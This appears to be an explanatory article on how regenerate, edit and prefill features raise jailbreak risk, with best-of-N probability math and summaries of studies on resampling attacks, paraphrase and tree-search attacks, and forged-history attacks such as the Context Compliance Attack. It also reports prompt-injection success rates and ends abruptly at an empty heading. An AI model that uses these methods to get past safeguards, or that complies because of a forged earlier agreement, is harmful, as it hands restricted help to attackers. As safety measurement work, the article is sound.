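# How Regenerate, Edit-History and Prefill Features Change the Robustness a Language Model Needs

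## What regenerate, edit and prefill do, and what they are for

Regenerate, edit and prefill are controls that companies offer to users of chat models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Regenerate produces another answer to the same message. Edit lets the user change something earlier in the conversation and get a new answer from that point. Prefill lets the user write the opening words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Most people use these controls to get a better email or tidier code. But developers train chat models to withhold some things, such as help with building a weapon, and this training sometimes fails. A user who can regenerate answers, edit the conversation or prefill a reply has more ways to reach a failure than one who asks only once. How much this matters depends on how a model produces a reply.

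### A reply is a series of random draws

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit. In *Chat Completions API*, a reference page from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a sample one-line greeting arrives as ten tokens, beginning with "Hello", an exclamation mark, a waving hand, "How" and "can". Developers can also request the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with the logarithms of their probabilities, to see what else the model could have written.

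The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a context c (all the text the model reads before it writes) and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already drawn, so the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. The per-sample failure rate, p, is the sum of P(y | c) over all answers that count as failures, meaning those that give the harmful content or help the developer wants withheld. Token probabilities, as usually computed, are never exactly zero, so p rarely is either.

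A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. Temperature 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At temperature 2 the unlikely token comes up about 3% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 about once in a million draws. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and regenerating becomes nearly pointless because the same answer keeps coming back. A related setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. With that share at 99% and the temperature at 1, the unlikely token in this example would never appear.

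Some providers restrict these settings. DeepSeek accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1, but the setting has no effect in "thinking" mode, where the model writes out reasoning before its answer. On Amazon's cloud service, developers using one of Anthropic's models must leave the temperature at 1.0 or not set it at all, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. A failure rate means little without the settings used to measure it, because a tester who measures p at a low temperature may badly understate the rate users see at the default.

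### Each request carries the whole conversation

Many of the programming interfaces behind chats are stateless, which means that the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests, even though the chat looks continuous to the user. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* explains that developers have to join all the previous turns together and send them again with each new message. OpenAI also describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", though it offers to store conversations on its own servers. Anthropic has a similar storage option in beta, but its interface is stateless by default.

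The client sends a list of messages, each labeled with a role: system (the developer's standing instructions), user, or assistant (the model). Anyone who controls the list also controls the labels. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude, and developers can write them themselves. OpenAI's interface reference describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model" in earlier exchanges. This can only be presumed because a sentence the model produced arrives in the same form as one that somebody typed under its name.

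### Three operations on one text

Seen this way, each feature is a single operation on the context.

Regenerate keeps c unchanged and draws another y from the same distribution. The failure rate p stays the same, and the number of attempts N increases by one. Sending an identical request through an API has the same effect.

Editing replaces the context c with another context c′ and samples a response from it. The failure rate under c′ may be higher or lower than under c. Correcting a typo will hardly change the rate, but adding an invented exchange in which the model has already agreed to help could change it a lot.

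Prefill adds words to the end of the context, inside the model's own turn, and the model generates only what comes after them. Anthropic illustrates this with a quiz question about the Latin for "ant" that has three lettered options. The developer supplies the start of the reply, up to and including an opening bracket, and limits the model to one token. The model returns only the letter C, so the developer's program has to join it to the supplied text. Prefill is a type of edit, but it has its own name because of its position. The first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses, and a prefill supplies those words instead of leaving the model to generate them.

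Developers can prefill a model's reasoning as well as its answer. DeepSeek has a beta option that lets them supply the beginning of the reasoning in thinking mode. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, the code change titled *server : Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API* makes the server treat the last message as the start of the reply if it has the assistant label. A comment in the code recommends this for modifying how reasoning models reason.

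### Whose words the user can change

Editing one's own message and editing the model's message are the same operation on the text, but companies treat them very differently.

Consumer apps let users edit prompts and regenerate responses. Gemini users can revise a prompt to get a new response, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. They can also regenerate a response without changing the prompt, but only the most recent one, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. Guideflow's *How to retry a response in a chat in Claude.ai* describes a retry button in the Claude app with a "With no changes" option. ChatGPT has both controls, but their limits have changed. In spring 2026, a user complained in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that older messages locked as soon as they sent a new one. By August, users in *Urgent regression*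 (2026) were editing and regenerating as usual, but were upset that the arrows for switching between versions had disappeared.

Users of these apps mostly can't edit the model's side of the conversation. ChatGPT users can't delete one of its replies and keep the rest, according to a forum answer to Bharat_Chourasiya in *Delete individual messages*. NerdsChalk's *ChatGPT Now Allows You To Edit Its Answers Right Inside the Chat* describes a partial exception, in which users can edit drafts such as emails inside a reply, but this is much more limited than inventing a turn in which the model agreed to something.

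Programming interfaces are less restrictive, because the developer holds the list of messages. Sometimes users can edit the model's messages without programming. Google's "playground", a web page for trying out its models, offered this option, and michox protested in *Please bring back the Edit function in the playground* when it disappeared for some users. The availability of prefill varies more. DeepSeek offers it in beta and Mistral AI, a French developer, offers it under the name "prefix", while Anthropic has withdrawn it from every Claude model after the 4.5 generation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface for its newest models also returns an error if someone has changed the text before a stored block of reasoning.

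None of these restrictions apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The user runs the code that generates the tokens and can have the model continue from any text.

| What the user controls | Consumer apps | Programming interfaces | Open-weight models run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing another answer | Yes; in Gemini, for the latest reply only | Yes, by sending the same request again | Yes, as often as the hardware allows |
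| Own earlier messages | Yes, with limits that differ by product | Yes | Yes |
| The model's earlier messages | Generally no | Often yes; the newest Claude models reject some edits | Yes |
| First words of the reply | Generally no | Yes with DeepSeek (beta) and Mistral AI; no with Claude models after 4.5 | Yes |
| Temperature | Generally no | On some models | Yes |

### Ordinary uses

These features exist because people find them useful, and any argument for removing one has to account for that. The most obvious use is replacing a reply that came out badly or never arrived. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* tells users whose chat has frozen to stop the response and click "Regenerate". Editing lets people fix a slip without starting over. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot chat* (2025) suggests that programmers edit messages to fix typos, add context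 and try other phrasings, with a switch for comparing the results.

In September 2025 OpenAI added branching to ChatGPT, which lets users copy a conversation up to any chosen message and continue in the copy, leaving the original intact. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature* (2025) compares this to working on a copy of a document, and gives a marketing team as an example of who might want it.

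Developers have their own reasons for rewriting conversation history. Conversations grow too long to send in full, so Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the exchange and select the relevant part for each call. Other developers replace older turns with a summary, which is called compaction, or insert reminders partway through. Anthropic considers all of these practices legitimate and thinks compaction is probably the most common reason developers will have to adjust their software for its new check.

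Prefill is mainly used to control the form of a reply. A program that expects JSON, a standard format for structured data, will fail to parse a reply that opens with a friendly sentence. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an Anthropic guide written when its then-current models still accepted prefill, recommends beginning the reply with an opening brace so that the model skips the introduction. Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, suggests prefill for the same purpose and for getting code without commentary. Huawei Cloud shows how to supply the first line of a Python function and have the model complete it. Structured outputs, which force the reply to follow a set pattern, are now a good substitute for prefill when the format is JSON. For other formats, a developer can ask for a particular opening in the system instructions, but this is a weaker substitute because,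 as Anthropic cautions, it doesn't guarantee that opening.

In one example from Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases*, a three-word prefix replaces a four-sentence instruction to make the model answer as a pirate who speaks only French, though the document warns that a prefix alone can give erratic results. In another, the developer opens every reply with a promise to answer carefully and respectfully, which makes it harder for a user's message to override the model's instructions. A note at the end says the same principle can get a model to answer where it would normally refuse, so whether a prefill protects or defeats a refusal depends on who writes it.

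Safety researchers depend on these controls too. They estimate how often a rare failure occurs by drawing thousands of samples from one context. They can invent a history to place a model forty turns into a conversation that has gone wrong, without waiting for one to occur. They can also prefill a bad first sentence to check whether the model recovers from it.

### Two users and one request

Two kinds of people might use these features to get an answer that the developer wants withheld. The first knowingly seeks harmful help. This user expects refusals, loses only time and money on each, and needs just one success. If the chat app is too restrictive, they can write a short script that sends the same request through a programming interface for hours, or they can use an open-weight model to avoid the interface's limits altogether.

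The other user isn't attacking anything. Imagine a man who has become convinced that his sister is poisoning him. He describes his symptoms, gets a careful answer that doesn't satisfy him, and keeps clicking regenerate until the fourth answer agrees with him. He may also edit his message to remove the line about not having slept for three days, which was perhaps what made the earlier answers so careful. He has no technical skill and makes only a few attempts, but he has selected the answer that suits him, and he may well take it for the model's considered view. Regenerating to choose an answer is also common in harmless settings. One of the ChatGPT users in *Urgent regression*, who relies on it for work and writing, routinely regenerates several times to choose the most appropriate answer.

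Suppose a model fails on a particular request once in 1,000 samples (p = 0.001) at the default temperature, with an unedited history and no prefill. This rate describes repeated samples of one request. An average over 1,000 different requests could also be 0.001 if the model always failed on one of them and never on the rest. A tester who sends the request once will see a proper refusal 999 times out of 1,000 and reasonably record a pass. A user who regenerates faces the same odds on each attempt, but the chance of at least one failure rises with every attempt. A user who edits the history or prefills the reply creates a new context with its own failure rate, which the tester did not measure.

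## How repeated attempts turn a rare failure into a likely one

### One request, many samples

A model that fails on a request with probability p gives an acceptable answer with probability 1 − p. Regenerated answers are independent draws, so the chance that N samples in a row are all acceptable is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one failure:

P(at least one failure in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

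If a model fails on a request an average of once in 1,000 samples, the chance of getting at least one failure is about 1% in 10 attempts, 9.5% in 100, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. The chance at 1,000 is below 100% because failures occur at random, so some runs of 1,000 samples contain two or three failures and 37% contain none.

If a model has a small probability p of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is close to N × p, as long as N × p is well below 1. Doubling the attempts therefore roughly doubles the risk. The chance reaches 50% after roughly 0.69/p attempts, or 693 if p is 1 in 1,000. If a developer makes the failure ten times rarer, the user needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of seeing it. Those extra attempts are tedious to make by clicking a button, but a script can make them with little effort from the user.

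The man who believes that his sister is poisoning him won't click regenerate 693 times, but he may need only a few clicks. If one in five samples supports his belief, four samples give him a 59% chance of seeing at least one that does. For users like him, the danger comes from failures that are already fairly common.

The formula doesn't apply when a user asks the question again below a refusal, because the refusal is then in the context and changes p.

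### A set of requests behaves differently

Testers usually send a few hundred different requests and report the share on which the model fails. Using that average as p in the formula can overstate the effect of repeated attempts, because some requests fail more often than others. Suppose a model fails 18% of the time on one request and never on another. The average is 9%, and with that value the formula predicts near-certain failure by the hundredth attempt. But the second request never works, so an attacker's success rate across the two can't rise above 50%.

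In a real set of requests, the failure rate varies from one request to another. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at failure rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β set the shape. When α is below 1, the density is concentrated near zero, which suits a safety-trained model that almost never fails on most requests and fails often on a few. One of the paper's simulations uses an α of 0.4 and a β of 4, which gives an average failure rate of about 9%, but half the requests have a rate below 4%, and 12% have a rate below 0.1%.

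The table compares that set with one in which every request has that set's average failure rate. The figures are attack success rates at N attempts (ASR@N), the share of requests with at least one failure among N samples.

| Attempts per request | Every request fails at 9.1% | Failure rates follow Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89% |
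| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96% |

To get the right-hand column, start from the requests that survive. A request with failure rate p gets through N attempts unbroken with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over all requests, with f(p) for the Beta density, gives the unbroken share:

1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The integral has a neat answer because multiplying the Beta density by (1 − p)^N only changes β into β + N. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves a power law:

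1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α) = 1.69 × N^(−0.4)

Multiplying the number of attempts by ten therefore leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken, whatever the starting number. A single request's chance of remaining unbroken falls much faster. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, that chance drops from 37% after 1,000 attempts to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

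After N attempts, most requests with a per-attempt failure probability p well above 1/N have broken, and most with p well below 1/N have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the density of p near zero scales as p^(α−1), that share shrinks as N^(−α).

The Beta curve is convenient here, but the power law depends only on how p is distributed near zero. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the density of p near zero is itself a power of p. (They use the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the unbroken share once success is high.) They then tested this on attack data for 159 harmful requests. For each request alone, survival fell exponentially, as expected from the simple formula, while for most models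 the average over requests followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attack broke every request within the sampling budget. Without a cluster of near-zero rates to slow the average, success rose faster than any power law.

The success rate at one attempt is therefore a bad guide to the success rate after many. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that succeeded less often at the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They also predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler baseline. But the fitted α and β apply only to one set of requests, one attack and one judge, so a developer who changes any of these has to fit them again.

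### What plain resampling finds

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured regeneration most directly, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and sent them to five open-weight models exactly as written, with no attempt to trick the models. For each request, they drew one answer at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as failures.

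| Model | Requests failed, one answer at temperature 0 | Requests failed at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one sample per request, the last four models' failure rates are within about a percentage point of each other, but after 10,000 samples they differ by up to 56 points. The ranking can also change. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but on more after about 1,000 samples per request. A company that allows ten regenerations and a company worried about automated attempts could reasonably choose different models from the same data.

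The judge matters more in all these figures than in an ordinary test, because its mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as the model's do.

If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in N samples is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless answers would, with 10,000 samples per request, report a failure on 63% of requests for a model that never fails.

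In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, again without changing the wording. The success rate was 100% with a crude check that looks only for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a stricter judge model and about 42% with an informal reading by hand. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. All three automated checks had given a rate of 0% when the model answered each request once, so even 42% is a large rise.

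The Olmo-3-7B result limits how much false alarms from the judge could have inflated the failure rates in the larger experiment. Only 17.9% of requests to that model showed a failure, so the judge can have raised false alarms on at most about 1 in 50,000 of its answers, assuming they were spread evenly across requests. Judges can err more on one model's style than on another's, so some of Llama's 74.0% may still be false alarms, but probably not most of it.

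### When the message changes too

Each rewording of a message has its own p, and these can differ greatly. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no instruction to disguise anything, and estimated p for each paraphrase with a method that needs far fewer samples than counting failures. Phi-4's failure rate on one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but on the worst paraphrase it was 19%. A user regenerating responses to the original request would need about 750,000 attempts for an even chance of a failure, compared with four for that paraphrase. Few people would try the worst of 25 paraphrases first, but trying 25 doesn't take long.

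Rewording also has a mathematical advantage over regenerating. Let q be the average of p over all the wordings a user might try. If the user picks a fresh random wording for each of N attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Picking one wording at random and using it for all N attempts can't give a higher chance on average, and may give a much lower one. Suppose the model fails 30% of the time on one wording in 100 and never fails on the others. A user who sticks with one random wording has at most a 1% chance of getting a failure, because the other 99% of wordings never produce one. A user who tries 500 fresh wordings has a 78% chance.

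In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) compared resending a harmful request unchanged with making small random changes to its characters before each attempt. They tested 159 requests on several companies' models, which are now old, and checked every apparent success by hand. With 500 attempts per request, the varied messages succeeded on 24% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% with GPT-4o and 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rates for the unchanged messages.

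Dividing through implies that the unchanged message succeeded on roughly 7%, 2.5% and 19% of requests. These figures measure the effect of regeneration alone on commercial models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 regenerations raised the failure rate about thirtyfold, from 0.6% on a single attempt to roughly 19%.

When Hughes and colleagues sent successful messages again unchanged, the messages worked only about 20% of the time across text, images and audio, and 30% of the time for text alone. They take this as a sign that the method exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable attacks. A persistent user has little reason to care, because five regenerations with a message that works 30% of the time give an 83% chance of at least one more harmful answer. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that an attacker must divide a budget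 between improving the message and drawing more answers to it, and that an unreliable message can still be useful.

Training can greatly reduce these rates. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a new training method that cut the same attack's success rate at 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. An existing defence did slightly better on Gemma2-2B, at 8%. These are small models, and success on 14% of requests still gives a user who cares about one of them a substantial chance, but the result shows that a high success rate at large N isn't inevitable.

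### What temperature zero does and does not fix

If random draws cause the failures, one remedy is to set the temperature to zero, which in principle makes the failure probability p either 0 or 1 for any given context.

In practice, answers still vary a little at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered one harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

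The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes users' requests in batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changing the number or version of the graphics chips, with the largest effects in models that reason at length before they answer. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, its deterministic software took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

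For safety, the variation that remains at temperature zero matters less than the choice of context. When Hughes and colleagues sent the same message repeatedly at temperature zero, 500 attempts succeeded barely more often than one, so the setting removes most of the advantage of regenerating. Temperature zero helped much less when the messages varied. Compared with temperature 1, it lowered the success rate after 10,000 attempts by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smallest and largest drops among the text models. Messages that had succeeded also tended to work either almost always or almost never at temperature zero, so a user who finds one that works can share it with some confidence that it will work for others.

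Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse when a harmful request is repeated. Each of four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Averaged over the models, the five answers to a request received more than one label for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

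Part of the 7.8% comes from inconsistency in the judge. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Larsen found 154 requests on which all five temperature-zero answers were identical, and the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. Stability also varied by type of request. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm met Larsen's threshold for instability. Many of the flips are therefore on requests where training may never have clearly taught the model whether to refuse.

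Full help was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers are too muddled to be useful. A higher temperature can lower the average failure rate while spreading failures over more requests. A tester who tries each request once would see this as an improvement, but a user who tries each one many times may get the model to fail on more of them.

Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer at temperature zero matches the majority label of all five answers 98.7% of the time. At 0.3, three answers are enough for more than 97% agreement. At 0.7 and 1.0, three answers don't reach 97%, and a tester needs five, or ten when mixing temperatures.

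This is sensible advice for finding out what a model usually does, but it doesn't protect against regeneration. If a request fails once in 1,000 samples, its majority label is "refusal", and a test of five samples will produce that label but miss the failure 99.5% of the time. Larsen's estimate that a user needs a median of two attempts to get full help has the same limit. It covers only the 454 pairs of request and model in which the model gave full help at least once in 20 answers, so it leaves out nearly all rare failures.

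### Recent closed models

The evidence on the strongest commercial models is more about attackers changing their messages than about regenerating replies to the same message. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests and later added Fable 5.1. A separate model, with its refusals removed, generated the attacks. In the strongest attack, a tree search, it wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising ones and rewrote them for up to three rounds. In another, it reworded the request once to be more persuasive, without seeing any reply. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the answer as harmful.

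| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The newest model did worst, though Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may explain some of the gap. The rates also depend on how many judges must agree. With the tree search and the persuasive rewrite pooled, Opus 4.8's failure rate is 5.76% under the four-of-five rule, 10.39% if one judge is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree. Fable 5 failed less often than Opus 4.8 in the tree search mostly because it often returned an empty reply. It did this on 44% of attempts across the two attacks. On the tree-search attempts that drew a reply, the two models failed at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%.

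Just over half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in its first round. Franco concludes that further effort brings an attacker diminishing returns. Failure rates that vary widely between requests would produce this pattern, because the easiest requests succeed first. Fable 5.1, for example, failed on 45.6% of attempts to get help with psychological manipulation but on only about 1% of those involving private data.

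Repeated searches can still add up, even when each one breaks fewer new requests than the last. Franco ran one tree search per request, and the result is compatible with very different success rates for a user who runs ten. If every request had the same 8.52% chance of breaking in each search on Opus 4.8, ten searches would break 59% of them. If the same 8.52% of requests broke every time and the others never did, ten searches would still break only 8.52%. A power law would give a figure between these two.

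Success rates for different numbers of attempts are available for two earlier Claude models on a related problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For one of them, Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The gap at 100 attempts indicates that failure rates are uneven. If the trend between 10 and 100 attempts continued, attacks would succeed about 79% of the time with 1,000 attempts.

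For Opus 4.6, the effect of repeated attempts depended on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

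## What changes when users can rewrite earlier turns

Regenerating draws again at the same failure rate p, whereas editing changes p itself. If a user tries N different contexts, with failure rates p₁ to p_N, the chance of at least one failure is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

When all the rates are equal, this is the formula for regenerating. When they differ, the highest rates have the most effect on the result, as they did among the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested.

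Rewording a refused request is the mildest edit. In a chat app, the edited message normally replaces the old one and everything below it, so the model answers the new wording with no sign that it refused the old one. A user can also repeatedly go back to the most promising reply so far and continue from there. The user has then chosen which replies stay in the conversation, even though the model wrote all of them. A developer using an API can go further and write the model's earlier turns, including an agreement to help that the model never gave.

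Many edits after a refusal are harmless. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and rewrote each to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. None of the originals came from the test sets of plainly harmful requests, so these edits mostly turned a doubtful request into an acceptable one. A developer who counted every rewording after a refusal as an attack would be wrong about most of them.

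### Branching as a search

Suppose a harmful answer takes three steps, each building on the last, and the model complies with each step one time in ten. A user who has to start over after every refusal needs three successes in a row. Getting past the first step takes 10 samples on average. Each try at the second step takes those 10 samples plus one more, and one try in ten works, so getting past it takes 10 × 11 = 110 samples. Getting past the third takes 10 × 111 = 1,110. A user who can return to the last compliant reply needs only 10 samples for each step, or 30 in all.

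For k steps that each succeed with probability p, the average number of samples is:

- with restarts: 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ
- with branching: k/p

With five steps instead of three, a user needs an average of 111,110 samples with restarts and 50 with branching. In the three-step example, a user limited to 50 samples has a 4% chance of success with restarts and an 89% chance with branching.

Even without branching, a user who meets a refusal at the third step can rephrase the request and continue the conversation instead of starting over. The refusal then stays in the context and may make the next attempt less likely to succeed. Success also depends on which reply came before, which gives branching an advantage because the user can generate several replies to one step and continue from the most forthcoming one.

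Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured part of the advantage that rewriting turns gives an attacker. Their automated attacker held conversations of up to seven turns. Whenever a reply was more guarded than the one before, it could try up to three alternatives before saving the turn to the history. Without these retries, its success rate against Llama 3 8B fell by about a fifth. When the researchers removed the history, so that every turn was a fresh request, the success rate fell by about a quarter.

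Users can also skew a conversation unintentionally by regenerating replies. Suppose a man who thinks his sister is poisoning him regenerates the model's answer until one agrees with him, then asks what he should do about her. The conversation history now shows the model accepting that she is guilty. The model did write that reply, but he selected it over the ones that disagreed, and it will make later answers more likely to agree with him.

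### Writing the model's side of the conversation

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, by Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025), describes the best-known test of an invented history, the Context Compliance Attack. The attack gives a model a made-up exchange in which it has already discussed a sensitive topic and offered to say more. Russinovich and Salem tried it on 18 models, with five trials for each of 11 tasks, ranging from a rant full of swearing to instructions for a pipe bomb. A model failed a task if it produced the restricted content in any trial, and the researchers checked all the answers by hand.

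Every model except the two Llama 2 models failed on most of the 11 tasks, usually at the first trial. Both Llama 3.1 models failed on all of them, GPT-4.5 on nine and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on six. The Llama 2 models resisted on every task. Russinovich and Salem blame the interfaces' stateless design, in which the server accepts whatever history the client sends.

The experiment shows that a forged history can work on many models, but it doesn't measure how much difference the forgery makes. It didn't test the same models on the same requests without the invented exchange, and some of them might have written the rant anyway.

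Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Response Attack*. They used a separate model to reword harmful requests and write a fake earlier answer, which they inserted into the history before a follow-up request. They tested eight models once per request at temperature zero and counted an answer as a failure only if the judge gave it the top harm score.

| What the model received | Average of eight models | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 8B |
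|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request, no forged answer | 48.5% | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Original request, forged answer and follow-up | 57.2% | 20.0% | 41.5% |
| Reworded request, forged answer and follow-up | 78.8% | 78.5% | 69.0% |
| The same, with a forged turn that only agrees to help | 40.5% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Reworded request, forged answer and follow-up, all in one user message | 74.8% | 79.5% | 56.0% |

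The forged answer and its follow-up raised the success rate by an average of about 30 percentage points over rewording alone. Miao and colleagues conclude that the forged answer is the main cause of the attack's success, which fits the average but not every model. On GPT-4.1, a forged answer after the original request succeeded only 20% of the time, much less often than rewording alone. A forged turn that only agreed to help did worse on average than no forged turn, so the content of the forged answer seems to matter more than the appearance of agreement.

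The last row shows that the model fails nearly as often when a user types an imaginary conversation into a single message as when the user forges the actual history. An app that locks the model's turns therefore removes only a little of the risk, at least for models like these.

One explanation for these results is that developers train models mainly to recognize harm in the user's request. Their training includes many examples of a harmful question followed by a refusal, and probably far fewer of a conversation in which the model has apparently been helping for some time and ought to stop. General training also makes them more likely to continue, because in ordinary text a speaker who has just explained something usually goes on explaining it.

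Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, compared two sorts of forged history and found that a model's resistance to one says little about its resistance to the other. The first made the model appear to have begun a harmful answer, and the second embedded the request in a word-substitution exercise. These are the success rates with a single attempt per request, on a set of 520 harmful requests:

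| Model | Forged beginning of an answer | Word-substitution exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 65.4% |

Llama 2's clean record in the Microsoft study therefore doesn't mean it resists forged histories in general. Meng and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1's developers had patched the weakness behind the first method. If so, the patch worked very well against that method but didn't help against the other.

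They also separated the effect of regenerating a reply from that of editing the request. In their main test, the attacker reworded the harmful request after each failure, and within ten attempts the better method succeeded on 89% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 82% with GPT-4o. When the attacker resent the same forged conversation unchanged, the success rate rose more slowly, and with the first method on Llama 2 7B it stayed near zero.

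There is less evidence on newer models, and it concerns milder requests. Jordan cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, complied with objectionable requests 32.7% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after a scripted exchange in which it had already complied with a smaller request. GPT-5 mini was released after the Microsoft study, so this doubling suggests that invented compliance still worked then. The result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to a forged history about weapons.

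### What a refusal in the history does

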